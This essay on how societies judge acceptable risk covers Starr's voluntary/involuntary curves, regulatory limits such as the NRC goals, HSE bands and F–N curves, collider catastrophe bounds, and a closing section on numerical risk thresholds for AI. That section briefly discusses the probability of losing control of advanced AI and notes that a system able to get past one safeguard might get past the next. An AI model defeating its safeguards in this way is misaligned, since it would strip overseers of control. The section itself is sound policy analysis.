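Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's data. They began with mining, where Starr had found that accident rates rose with about the cube of the wage. They pointed out that only part of a miner's wage is payment for danger, since people in safe jobs earn wages too. When they subtracted $2 an hour as basic pay for a coal miner in 1967, accident rates rose roughly in proportion to the remainder. Larger mines also tended to pay more than smaller ones despite having fewer accidents, so something besides danger was affecting wages.

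The rest of the law was no better supported. For voluntary activities, the curve that best fitted Starr's points had an exponent of 1.8. The involuntary curve rested on four points, and Starr had assigned no benefit to one of them, natural hazards. Without it, the other three gave an exponent of about 6. Doubling the benefit multiplies acceptable risk by about 3.5 if the exponent is 1.8, and by 64 if it is 6.

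The exponents also undermine the factor of a thousand. If voluntary risk rises with *B*¹·⁸ and involuntary risk with *B*⁶, the ratio between them changes with the benefit. A thousandfold gap at one level of benefit would disappear at a level about five times higher, where the two curves cross. Otway and Cohen thought that choice and control probably do affect which risks people accept, but they called any numerical ratio drawn from these data speculative.

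They gave an example of how much depended on the assumptions. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, but the output of the whole electricity, gas and sanitation industry was only about $100 per person. They did not claim that either figure was right. Under a cubic law, however, a tenfold change in benefit means a thousandfold change in acceptable risk, as large as the gap Starr had found between voluntary and involuntary risks.

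Otway and Cohen offered a simpler explanation for the rise in driving. Driving grew about sevenfold while disposable income grew about fourfold after inflation, so people may have bought cars because they could now afford them. Records of how many people drove and how many died do not show how dangerous drivers believed driving was or what alternatives they had. Otway and Cohen concluded that simple mathematical laws relating risk to benefit probably do not exist.

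Motor vehicles were one of the four points on the *involuntary* curve. Someone who lives miles from work and has no bus has little choice about driving, even though driving is the usual example of a risk people choose.

Starr's treatment of the Vietnam War shows that a death rate is weak evidence of acceptance. He assumed that society expected some long-range benefit from the war, and found that its risk to society as a whole was close to the ordinary risk from disease, a level that was acceptable by his yardstick. Yet hundreds of thousands of Americans marched to end the war in the year he published his paper.

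### Asking people instead

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues put Starr's question to people directly. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, for numerical ratings of 30 activities and technologies, including motor vehicles and nuclear power. The ratings covered the risk, the benefit to society and the level of risk that would be acceptable. The members also rated nine features of the risks, such as whether people took them voluntarily.

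Respondents generally considered the present risks too high. They also saw little systematic relation between the risks and benefits of the 30 items, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that society had already found the right balance. But they said they would accept higher risks from more beneficial activities. Starr seems to have been right that people will accept more risk for a greater benefit, but he was wrong to assume that existing risks already reflected this.

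A sample of 76 members of one organisation cannot represent a whole country. But Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, report that studies of this kind consistently found the same dissatisfaction with most current risks. A more serious problem is that respondents give up nothing by asking for more safety. It is easy to say that driving should be much safer when nobody mentions speed limits or the price of a car. Such answers cannot be used to decide how much a government should spend, but they are enough to rebut the claim that people approve of the present toll, because people who call a risk too high do not approve of it, however often they drive.

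The questionnaires also complicate Starr's division between voluntary and involuntary risks. Slovic and colleagues found that acceptance also depended on familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe. These qualities tend to occur together. People who call a hazard voluntary usually also call it controllable and well known, so an apparent preference for voluntary risks may partly be a preference for risks that people understand or think they can manage.

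Many drivers overrate their own driving. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) cites studies in which the great majority of people considered themselves better than average drivers. Experience does little to correct them, because even someone who drives too fast and too close to the car in front gets home safely on trip after trip, and news reports of accidents are always about other people. A driver who knows the national death rate but thinks it applies to worse drivers has accepted only the lower rate he imagines for himself.

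### A toll that keeps changing

Governments do not act as if they accept road deaths either. Money and Banking's *Making driving safe* (2015) cites an estimate, from a study covering 1960 to 2002, that American vehicle safety standards save about 20,000 lives a year and have cut the probability of dying in a crash by 40 per cent. The standards add about $950 to the price of each new car, or about $15 billion a year in total.

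A table from a 1975 study by the American nuclear regulator, reprinted in the CMA manual, put the annual risk of dying in a motor accident at about 1 in 4,000. By 1990 a common figure was 1 in 5,000, and in 2025 the risk was about 1 in 9,300, less than half the first figure. Anyone who says that society accepts road deaths "at rate *r*" has to choose among these rates. Saying that society accepted each rate in its own time makes the claim untestable, because any death rate would then count as accepted. Starr wrote of trial, error and correction, which is a better description because the correction is still going on and society has not yet settled on a rate it accepts.

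People's tolerance of road deaths shows that most would rather have roads at the present level of danger than no roads, and that there are limits to what they will give up to make driving safer. These judgments about cars depend on what cars are good for and how else people could travel, so they don't show whether the same people would accept an equal danger in return for something else, or for nothing.

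### The sheer size fallacy and its converse

The sheer size fallacy is to infer that someone who accepts a larger risk should accept a smaller one, and its converse is to infer that someone who refuses a smaller risk should refuse a larger one. By the converse reasoning, a parent who will not buy sweets containing a slightly hazardous dye would have to refuse an operation that could save her child's life, because surgery is far more dangerous. The converse is more tempting to people who fear catastrophes. They may argue that a society that bans a faintly toxic food additive cannot consistently permit a technology with a larger chance of killing people, but whether it can depends on what the technology offers and whether there is a safer way to get it.

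Both inferences assume that people accept or refuse a risk by itself. In practice, people choose between options that each combine a risk with other things, such as the cure offered by the child's operation or the brighter sweet produced by the dye. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, adds that it matters who bears the danger. If I can earn a fortune by exposing somebody to a given chance of death, the risk is the same whether that person is me or a stranger, but most people will not find the two cases equally acceptable.

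Inferring from the acceptance of a larger risk that a smaller one is acceptable can still be sound. If the two are alternative ways of getting the same thing, the smaller risk is better on safety grounds. If they are not alternatives, someone who accepts the larger risk may have no good reason to refuse the smaller one if the two are alike in their benefits, in who consents to them and can control them, and in who gains and who suffers. Even then, these risks add up, so a person who has accepted ten dangers may reasonably refuse an eleventh that is smaller than any of them.

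According to the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, Americans in 1982–86 were 70 times as likely to die on a car trip as on a scheduled flight over the same route. The comparison is fair because the traveller arrives at the same place, bears the risk either way and can choose either option. Someone who accepts the danger of driving there has no safety reason to refuse the plane. The one obvious difference is that the driver has control, but control makes a journey safer only if the driver is good. The average also hides wide variation. According to the CMA manual, speeding home from a party just before dawn is about a hundred times as dangerous as driving to the supermarket, so for a sober driver in daylight the gap may be much smaller than 70. The comparison is still fair, but it needs better figures.

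**Driving and living beside a chemical plant.** Suppose a plant gives each of its 5,000 neighbours an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of death a year. This is about a tenth of the American road risk, or one expected death every 20 years. The manager tells a public meeting that everyone in the room accepted ten times as much danger by owning a car. But the residents did not choose between the plant and their cars. Driving gets them to work, while most of the plant's profit may go to people who live elsewhere. They can also make driving safer by slowing down or wearing seat belts, but they can do nothing about a leaking valve, and moving house is expensive.

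If a filter would remove the danger, the useful comparison is between the plant with the filter and the plant without it. That depends on what the filter costs and who should pay for it, and the number of deaths on the nearest highway does not help to answer either question. The manager's argument would also work for every later plant. Twenty plants, each adding a tenth of the road risk, would together add twice the road risk, yet each manager could truthfully say that his own plant was much safer than driving. The plant may still be acceptable. It may provide most of the jobs in the town, and the residents may decide that the jobs justify a 1 in 100,000 risk, but then their reason for accepting the risk is the jobs rather than the comparison with driving.

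**Driving and a catastrophe imposed on everyone.** Suppose that a company's research is as likely to kill everyone in a given year as the roads are to kill a given American. This risk differs from driving even more than the plant's does. The plant's neighbours could move away, but nobody can move out of range of this research, and people who will never use its results face the same danger as the shareholders.

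A defender of the comparison can point out that roads also impose risks. Wittasek's sales pitch counted about 7,000 people a year who died while walking near a car, and the CMA manual's table of purely involuntary risks puts the risk of being struck by an automobile in the United States at 1 in 20,000 a year. So society does tolerate exposing people to danger without asking each of them, which defeats the claim that imposing risks without individual consent is always wrong. The usual justification for the roads is that nearly everyone gains from them, including pedestrians, who eat food that came by lorry and may one day need an ambulance. The company could say something similar if its research promised cures for everyone. It would then have to show that the cures were likely, that they would be widely shared, and that no safer research could produce them. Citing road deaths doesn't establish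 any of these claims about the research.

Society arrived at its present treatment of cars by watching people die and then changing the cars, the roads and the law. It cannot do this with a catastrophe that kills everyone, however widely the benefits of taking the risk are shared, because nobody would be left to make the changes. So even if Starr was right that trial and error leads to acceptable levels of risk, it cannot do so here. A lack of public outcry before such a catastrophe is weak evidence that people have weighed the risk and found it acceptable.

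These objections about consent apply to catastrophes that somebody causes. They don't apply to asteroids, which nobody imposes on the world or profits from. That leaves only the decision of how much to spend on looking for asteroids when the same money could make roads safer, and the relative sizes of risks matter a great deal in such decisions.

### The case for comparing sizes

In *Risk Within Reason*, Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) argue that people lose their lives because society gives too little attention to the size of risks. In their view, society gives too much weight to vivid but improbable dangers, such as terrorism and traces of carcinogens, and too little to cars and diet. People find it hard to tell a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 100,000, though the second is a hundred times as large. They mention parents who would never leave a sleeping baby alone at home during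 a ten-minute errand, although taking the baby in the car is riskier.

The losses can be large. The vehicle standards described above cost about $750,000 for each life saved. If the government had spent the same $15 billion a year on a more frightening hazard, at $15 million a life, it would have saved 1,000 people a year instead of 20,000. The other 19,000 would have died, and the familiarity of the cause would be little comfort to their families. Anyone who dismisses all comparisons between unlike risks has to explain why these additional deaths would not matter.

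Consent may also deserve less weight than the contrast between skiers and factory neighbours suggests. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that voluntariness is a matter of degree, which usually depends on whether people know about a risk and how difficult or expensive it would be for them to avoid it. A commuter with no other way to get to work is in some respects less able to avoid a risk than a tenant who could easily move away from a factory. Few people who care about consent would turn Starr's factor of a thousand into a rule for government spending, since the government would then spend as much to save one person from an involuntary risk as to save a thousand from voluntary ones.

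All this strongly supports comparing risks when deciding where to spend money on safety, but it gives much less support to the argument from everyday deaths. The best use of the next million dollars depends on how many deaths it would prevent, not just on the size of the risk. Zeckhauser and Viscusi also think society does too little about cars. If they are right, the present road toll is partly the result of a mistake, and using it as the standard for other risks would repeat that mistake.

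They believe that people often give too much weight to certain dangers, including hard-to-estimate ones from frontier technologies. But they distinguish uncertainty about probabilities from *ignorance*, in which people cannot even list what might happen, and they warn that the potential for bad decisions is particularly great under ignorance. A society can err by refusing a harmless technology as well as by allowing a dangerous one.

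### Which comparisons people accept as fair

Comparisons between unlike risks can go wrong partly because the speaker and the audience may mean different things by "risk". In the studies that Slovic and colleagues review, experts' ratings of risk closely followed the number of deaths a year. Lay people could estimate deaths fairly well when asked, but their ratings of "risk" also reflected factors such as danger to future generations. A resident who hears a plant manager say that the plant is less risky than driving may believe the death figures behind the claim and still think that the manager has avoided her question.

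The psychologist Paul Slovic, with Vincent Covello and Peter Sandman, wrote the CMA manual to help managers at such meetings. They ranked comparisons by how acceptable they expected the public to find them. Near the top were comparisons of the same risk at two different times and comparisons of a risk with an official standard. Comparisons of alternative solutions to the same problem came a little lower, and comparisons of unrelated risks came last. They advise that comparing a chemical plant with smoking, or with driving without a seat belt, is "seldom appropriate or successful", even when the figures are right.

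The manual nevertheless reprints many tables of the kind it warns against. One lists activities that supposedly each carry a one-in-a-million risk of death, including traveling 300 miles by car, spending six minutes in a canoe and living within 20 miles of a nuclear power plant for 150 years. Some of these figures come from counting deaths and others from theoretical models, so they are not equally reliable. The manual includes a warning under the tables that using the data to compare risks "can damage your credibility".

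Their ranking was a judgment, and an early test did not support it. In 1990, Emilie Roth and her colleagues, including Fischhoff, reported asking four groups of people to rate the acceptability of 14 sample comparisons from the manual. The ratings did not correlate with the ranking. This is a reason to doubt that the public will always resent a comparison with driving. It does not show that the comparison is sound, since people can accept a bad argument. The participants were also judging sentences on paper, and people who live next to a real plant and distrust its manager may be less forgiving.

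## Safety limits derived from everyday accidents

Regulators have used statistics on everyday accidents, such as car crashes, to set the highest risk that a factory may impose on anyone, and they usually go on to require a lower one. A plant manager who tells his neighbours that driving is more dangerous than his factory is using the same kind of statistics, but to argue that they should accept the plant. That is a stronger conclusion than regulators draw from the comparison, and the neighbours may not welcome it.

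### A thousandth of the accident rate

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted two numerical goals for nuclear power stations, which one of its staff papers restates. The first is that, for an average person living near a plant, the risk of dying during or soon after a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of the same risk from all the other accidents that Americans generally face. The second is that the plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

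Accidents of every kind then killed roughly 5 Americans in 10,000 each year, which makes the first limit

0.0005 × 0.001 = 0.0000005, or 1 in 2 million a year.

Cancer killed about 2 in 1,000 people a year, so the second limit is about 1 in 500,000 a year. The risk of dying on American roads in 2025 was more than 200 times the first limit.

The figure of 0.1 per cent did not follow from the accident statistics. Many commenters from the nuclear industry preferred 1 per cent, which would have allowed ten times the risk. The goals are not regulations, so a plant can miss them without breaking a rule, but they have influenced how the NRC decides whether to require changes at existing plants.

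This is a better use of everyday accidents than the manager's. The limit is meant to keep the plant's added risk so small that living next to it is hardly more dangerous than living somewhere else, and it doesn't depend on people having agreed to anything by driving. But tying the limit to the accident rate has the odd result that if accident deaths doubled, a plant could become twice as dangerous and still meet the goal.

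The first goal also does not depend on how many people live near the plant. An accident that would kill all of them and has a 1 in 2 million chance of happening each year just meets the goal, whether 200 people live there or 50,000.

### The British bands

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, sorts risks into three bands. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets the upper limit of the tolerable band at an annual individual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider ...". Anything higher is normally unacceptable, whatever its benefits. A risk below 1 in a million per year is "broadly acceptable" for both groups.

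HSE based its limit for the public on the risks that workers accept, not on road deaths. Its 1992 document on nuclear power stations put the highest risk that any large group of workers ordinarily accepted at about 1 in 1,000. Only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, ran a higher risk. HSE decided that the public should face no more than a tenth of this 1 in 1,000, and then remarked that the result equalled the average British risk of dying in a traffic accident. Because the limit rests on what miners and roofers put up with, it has the same weakness as Starr's method, since a man may work on roofs because he has no better job.

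HSE did use everyday risks to explain the lower boundary. It compared a risk of 1 in a million with the chance of being electrocuted at home, and noted that this was about a hundred times lower than the risk from traffic. HSE called such a risk "not altogether negligible", but thought it would not change anyone's ordinary behaviour as long as there was some benefit and somebody was taking proper precautions. In 2001 HSE added that electricity saves many more lives than it takes, by lighting and heating homes and running life-support machines, which is a reason to accept the risk from electricity in particular.

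Between the two boundaries, whoever creates a risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The philosopher Jonathan Wolff gives an example in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*. A type of machine kills 1 in 10,000 of its operators each year, so a factory with 1,000 operators can expect 0.1 deaths a year. A modification that halved the risk would prevent half a death over ten years. If the government values preventing a death at £1 million, the factory should make the change when it costs less than £500,000. HSE is stricter, and lets an employer refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The operators' risk is no higher than an ordinary motorist's, but the employer must still reduce it if the cost is reasonable.

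HSE sometimes acts even on risks in the lowest band. In the late 1990s, gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, a risk low enough to count as broadly acceptable. HSE nevertheless pursued landlords who skipped cheap safety checks on their tenants' heaters, because the victims were often young people with little say in the matter. HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". Construction killed about 1 in 21,000 of its workers in 1999–2000, far below the permitted 1 in 1,000. Britain's present nuclear regulator, ONR, still links its decisions to the 2001 framework, but that framework relies mostly on ALARP and on concerns other than the size of the risk.

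### Accidents that kill many at once

HSE uses the example of a supermarket near a chemical plant to show that limits on individual risk don't account for how many people one accident could harm. Someone living in a house at the same spot would have a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of receiving a dangerous dose of gas. A shopper who spends an hour a week there has only 1/168 of that exposure, so the shopper's risk is about 1 in 17 million a year, which is very low by the individual standard. But the shop is full of people all day, and a large leak could harm hundreds of them. HSE therefore treats a shop holding 300 people at its busiest as the equivalent of 30 houses when it advises planners.

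A limit on large accidents also accounts for effects that are not included in each person's risk of death. A reactor accident can make land and buildings unusable for a long time, and the political response to a railway disaster depends very little on the average passenger's risk. Dutch planners had similar reasons for adding a standard for *group risk* to their individual limit of 1 in a million a year for new homes near hazardous plants. The individual limit protects each resident equally, but it is the same for a farmhouse as for a tower block, where one accident could kill many more people.

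Both countries expressed the extra standard with an *F–N curve*, a graph of the yearly frequency *F* of accidents that kill *N* or more people. The British version came from Canvey Island, a cluster of oil and chemical installations on the Thames. HSE calculated the risks there, the operators made improvements, Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers decided that what remained was just tolerable. A government committee on dangerous substances then took one point from that case, 500 deaths at a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, and drew a line through it on which *F* falls in proportion as *N* rises. Since 500 × 1/5,000 = 0.1, the line is

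*F* = 0.1 / *N*

In 2001 HSE proposed a stricter point for a single industrial site, 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year. Extended with the same slope, it gives *F* = 0.01 / *N*. The Dutch line was steeper:

*F* = 0.001 / *N*²

| Deaths in one accident | Canvey line | 2001 point, same slope | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100 a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
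| 1,000 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |

On the British lines, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare, while on the Dutch line it must be a hundred times as rare. The Dutch therefore gave large accidents extra weight beyond their number of deaths, and the British committee deliberately did not. Whether a death counts for more when it comes with others is a moral question, and the answer greatly affects the permitted frequency. At 1,000 deaths, the Canvey line permits a frequency 100,000 times as high as the Dutch line does.

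None of these lines measures what society accepts in general. Canvey Island was one place, and the ministers who judged its risk "just tolerable" would otherwise have had to close or rebuild existing plants. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a football stadium.

### Self-driving cars, where the comparison fits

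The British bands cover nuclear power and the railways but not road travel, the most familiar comparison risk. Wolff compares road and rail to show what this exemption can lead to. When he wrote, about 3,500 people a year were dying on British roads, while train accidents killed about six passengers a year. Yet the railways had spent some £585 million on equipment to stop trains running through red lights, at £5 million to £20 million for each life saved.

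He also describes the aftermath of the Hatfield derailment, which killed four people. The railways imposed speed restrictions across the network while engineers checked the track, and trains became so unreliable that passengers drove instead. By one estimate, as many as five extra people died on the roads in the first month. The comparison is fair because road and rail, like driving and flying, are alternatives.

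Self-driving cars, Bloom's example, fit even better because their risk replaces that of a human driver on the same journey. If cars 10 per cent safer than human drivers had covered every mile driven in the United States in 2025, about 3,700 fewer people would have died.

In 2025 researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published a study of 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver. They compared the taxis' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities, counting every crash involving a taxi, whoever caused it. The taxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse, and 92 per cent fewer that injured a pedestrian. Waymo has an interest in the result and chose where its cars operated, but differences this large would remain even after substantial correction for bias.

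The study measures crashes and injuries. It cannot say much about deaths. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have

56.7 million × 1.10 ÷ 100 million ≈ 0.6 deaths

over the same distance, and showing that the taxis do better on deaths alone would take hundreds of millions of miles. The inference from fewer serious injuries to fewer deaths is reasonable all the same, because the same kinds of crash tend to cause both.

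People disagree about how much safer than human drivers self-driving cars should be. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in 2017 that allowing the cars on the roads once they were slightly safer than the average driver would probably save more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. The public seems to want a larger safety margin. Peng Liu and colleagues reported in 2019 that the people they surveyed would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were about four to five times as safe as human drivers.

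People have reasons beyond squeamishness about machines to demand that driverless cars be safer than the average human driver. That average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful, sober driver would be worse off switching to a car that only matched it. A driverless fleet could also reduce total deaths while killing more cyclists. If cheap rides lead people to make more trips, those extra trips add risk without replacing any human driving. Human drivers never all fail at once, but every car in a fleet may run the same software, so a bad update could cause thousands of crashes in a day.

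These are good reasons to look beyond the average and to avoid updating every car in a fleet at once, but not to keep a car off the road if allowing it would reduce deaths in every group.

### The colliders

In the late 1990s, some people worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), then under construction at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would absorb the atomic nuclei around it until it had consumed the Earth. Most physicists found the theoretical arguments against this convincing, but two groups also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. One group derived limits on the danger from the fact that cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years, in collisions somewhat like the collider's, without destroying it. The other, led by Arnon Dar, used the rate at which stars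 explode and concluded that the chance of a rapid catastrophe over RHIC's ten-year run was below 2 in 100 million.

The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, asked whether that was low enough. The world then had about six billion people, so

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths.

Kent was sure that RHIC would never have received permission if everyone had known that it would kill exactly 120 people. He argued that a gamble with 120 expected deaths is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. Hansson might not accept this for an isolated choice, but anyone who rejects the expected-deaths calculation needs another reason for calling the risk negligible.

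The physicists had also made more elementary mistakes. Dar's group wrote that its result showed RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and at a risk of 2 in 100 million per run, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point is about 63 per cent. The other group described one of its limits, about 1 in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". It dropped such judgements from its revised paper after Kent objected.

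All of these figures are *upper bounds*, the highest risks that the evidence about the Moon or the stars could not exclude. The actual risk may well have been zero. Kent judges a bound by asking whether we would go ahead if we knew the risk was that high. If we would not, the bound alone is not reassuring, though other arguments may be.

He then tried an established standard. Britain's radiation protection board required the designers of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk until it was below 1 in a million a year for the people most exposed. Kent took a typical accident of this kind to kill about five people. Scaled to the population of the world, the same number of expected deaths gives

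0.000001 × 5 ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

Kent wanted the risk to be well below this limit, since the limit leaves out the value of future generations and any special aversion to catastrophe. Borel reached the same number by a similar division, but for a daily risk. The bound from exploding stars, spread over ten years, is 2 in a billion a year, about two million times the limit. Kent lowered the requirement to 10⁻²² after counting the people who might live over the next billion years.

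The figure of 10⁻¹⁵ depends heavily on which everyday standard one applies. The Canvey line, extended far beyond its intended use to six billion deaths, would permit a frequency of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ a year. The Dutch line would permit about 3 × 10⁻²³. The bound of 2 in a billion exceeds both limits, the more lenient one by a factor of about 120. But it would easily meet the NRC's goal for prompt deaths, which considers the risk to one average person, and HSE's threshold of 1 in a million. Someone who says that the end of the world is "safer than living near a reactor" can therefore correctly quote a real regulatory limit, although that limit was never meant for an accident that kills everyone.

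### Replies to Kent

Alvaro de Rujula, who led the panel that examined the question for the European laboratory CERN, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent reports no argument for this view, but he answers several other replies he had received.

One objection is that he counts an experiment's possible harms but leaves out its benefits. He partly concedes this, because basic physics might one day lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and even a very small chance of that could outweigh a risk of 10⁻¹⁵. This seems to be a serious problem for such a strict limit. It helps a defender of the original bound much less, because they would have to argue that the experiment was worth 120 lives. Anyone who appeals to benefits is also no longer claiming that the risk is negligible.

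Others told Kent that standards like his would stop progress. He answers that nobody had tried very hard to meet them, and that more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the bounds at RHIC. Stricter standards would delay some experiments and might rule out a few, which he finds acceptable.

The reply closest to the argument from everyday deaths is what Kent calls the argument of dominant risk. An asteroid ten kilometres across strikes the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well cause human extinction. On this view, an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural one, so anything below about 1 in a billion a year passes the "asteroid test". Officials at Brookhaven and CERN discussed versions of it. Kent found that the argument persuaded many thoughtful people, but he agrees with the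 many others who thought it irrational. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not justify those deaths by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes. The argument repeats the sheer size fallacy with asteroids in place of cars, and using a smaller number does not fix it. The asteroid risk used as the yardstick is also one that people are trying to reduce, by working on ways to deflect asteroids.

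The best defence of RHIC was that physical theory gives good reasons to think killer strangelets impossible, an argument Kent chose not to assess. If the theory is right, the probability is zero and passes any test, so the defence depends on how likely the theory, or somebody's use of it, is to be wrong. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent calls even a one-in-a-million chance of error alarmingly high when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point to a demonstrated flaw in a physics argument that had been pivotal in RHIC's safety assessment. It's hard to see how any group of physicists could show that they had met a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ when the chance of a mistake in their own reasoning is so much larger.

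### Numerical limits for AI

Some researchers want similar limits for artificial intelligence. In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that AI companies set *risk thresholds*, which state how likely a given amount of harm is allowed to be. They cited industries such as nuclear power and aviation that already use such thresholds. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues urged AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a very advanced system. They called this probability the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton, who had considered whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere.

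A safety limit copied from another industry can be far too lenient. British inspectors want a large release from a nuclear reactor to happen no more than once in 10 million years of operation. The same annual probability of human extinction, with eight billion people alive, amounts to 800 expected deaths a year. Designers of airliners aim for a chance of catastrophic failure of about one in a billion per flight hour. An AI system that ran all year with that hourly chance of causing extinction would account for about 70,000 expected deaths a year. Anyone who borrows a limit therefore has to adjust it for the number of people who would die, as Kent did. The F–N lines show that there is no agreed way to do this.

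The more basic objection is that nobody could verify the result. Engineers at a nuclear plant build up a tiny probability from larger ones that they can test. HSE's 1992 document gives a simplified example. If the main pumps fail once in 100 years, and the shutdown system fails once in every 100,000 times that the plant needs it, both will fail together about once in 10 million years:

1/100 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000.

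The multiplication is valid only if no single fault can disable both systems. Even then, HSE warned against taking the results literally, because analysts may have overlooked something or someone may deliberately interfere with the plant. It was stricter about software. Because nobody can test a program on every possible input, HSE would not accept a claim that a computer-based safety system would fail less than about once in every 10,000 times the reactor needed it. Engineers had to add a simpler, hard-wired system as a backup.

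An advanced AI system is much harder to analyse than reactor software, which its designers wrote to a specification and kept as simple as they could. The AI system's safeguards have no long record of failures from which to estimate how often they fail. They may also not fail independently, since a system that can get past one safeguard might use the same ability to get past the next. Vermeer's complaint about untestable assumptions applies equally to a company's claim that its risk is below one in a million.

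Compton's own figure does little to recommend the method. According to the writer Pearl Buck, Compton said that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. Kent looked for these calculations. The Los Alamos report on the subject gives physical reasons why the atmosphere would not ignite, but no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too high.

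Supporters of a limit can answer that it rightly puts the burden of proof on companies, and that if a company cannot show its system is safe enough, regulators ought to know. But a company under pressure to produce a number will produce one, and an outsider has little chance of telling a careful estimate from a convenient one. Koessler and her colleagues accept much of this. They want companies to use risk thresholds to help decide which abilities in an AI system should trigger extra precautions, and then to rely mainly on tests for those abilities when deciding whether to go ahead.

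Regulators have also acted without estimating the probability of harm when they could find no reliable way to control a hazard. In 1967 Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that readily turns from a solid into a vapour, because employers could not reliably keep it away from their workers. Such bans are rare, according to HSE, because engineers can usually find a way to control a hazard. The decision to ban 2-naphthylamine was also fairly easy because manufacturers had safer substitutes.

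## Estimating the probability of an event that has never happened

A limit on a risk is useful only if somebody can estimate the risk. The argument from everyday deaths also requires an estimate, since it claims that the catastrophe is no more dangerous than the roads. A statistician can start from last year's road deaths to estimate next year's, but a catastrophe that has never happened has no such record, so people usually look for past events that resemble it.

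### One case, many classes

The logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten people with consumption. John Smith is an Englishman with consumption. Both statistics apply to him, but they support opposite conclusions about whether he should go. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Every case belongs to many classes, the frequency of an outcome differs between them, and the frequencies don't determine which class to use.

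Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, so Smith's doctor would look for records of consumptive Englishmen in Madeira. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that thinking of probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't avoid the problem. Anyone forming a belief about Smith has to decide which facts about him to take into account, and the probability depends on that choice.

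Drivers belong to many classes too, but this causes little trouble. If we use the state death rates quoted earlier and treat every death as a driver's, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year has an annual risk of death of about 1 in 21,000 in Rhode Island and 1 in 6,300 in New Mexico. An insurer can narrow the class further by age or type of car. The estimates differ by a factor of about three, and next year's crashes will show which class gave the best prediction.

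The estimated probability of a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed countries depends on the class of past cases used. If the class is the years since 1945, the frequency of such wars is zero. If it is centuries of European history, great powers fought each other in nearly all of them. If it is new weapons that armies adopted, most were eventually used in battle. Reichenbach's advice doesn't help, because the narrowest class contains no such wars, and any class wide enough to supply statistics consists mostly of cases that may differ from this one in decisive ways. Someone who says that a nuclear war is unlikely because there has never been one has chosen the years since 1945 as the class without arguing for it. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* concludes more generally that past events cannot supply a probability for the most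 severe catastrophes, since none has occurred.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that past events are a poor guide to the probability of extinction caused by AI. They grant that no reference class is ever simply correct, but a driver's estimated risk might vary by only 20 per cent with the choice of past data, which is good enough for an insurer. They think the classes proposed for AI, such as the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, are no evidence of whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. By choosing and combining such classes differently, analysts can get any probability of extinction from AI by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Forecasters who rely on judgment disagree widely too. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research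 Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median forecasting expert gave 0.38 per cent. Spread evenly over 78 years, the first figure is nearly four times the American road risk and the second is about half of it.

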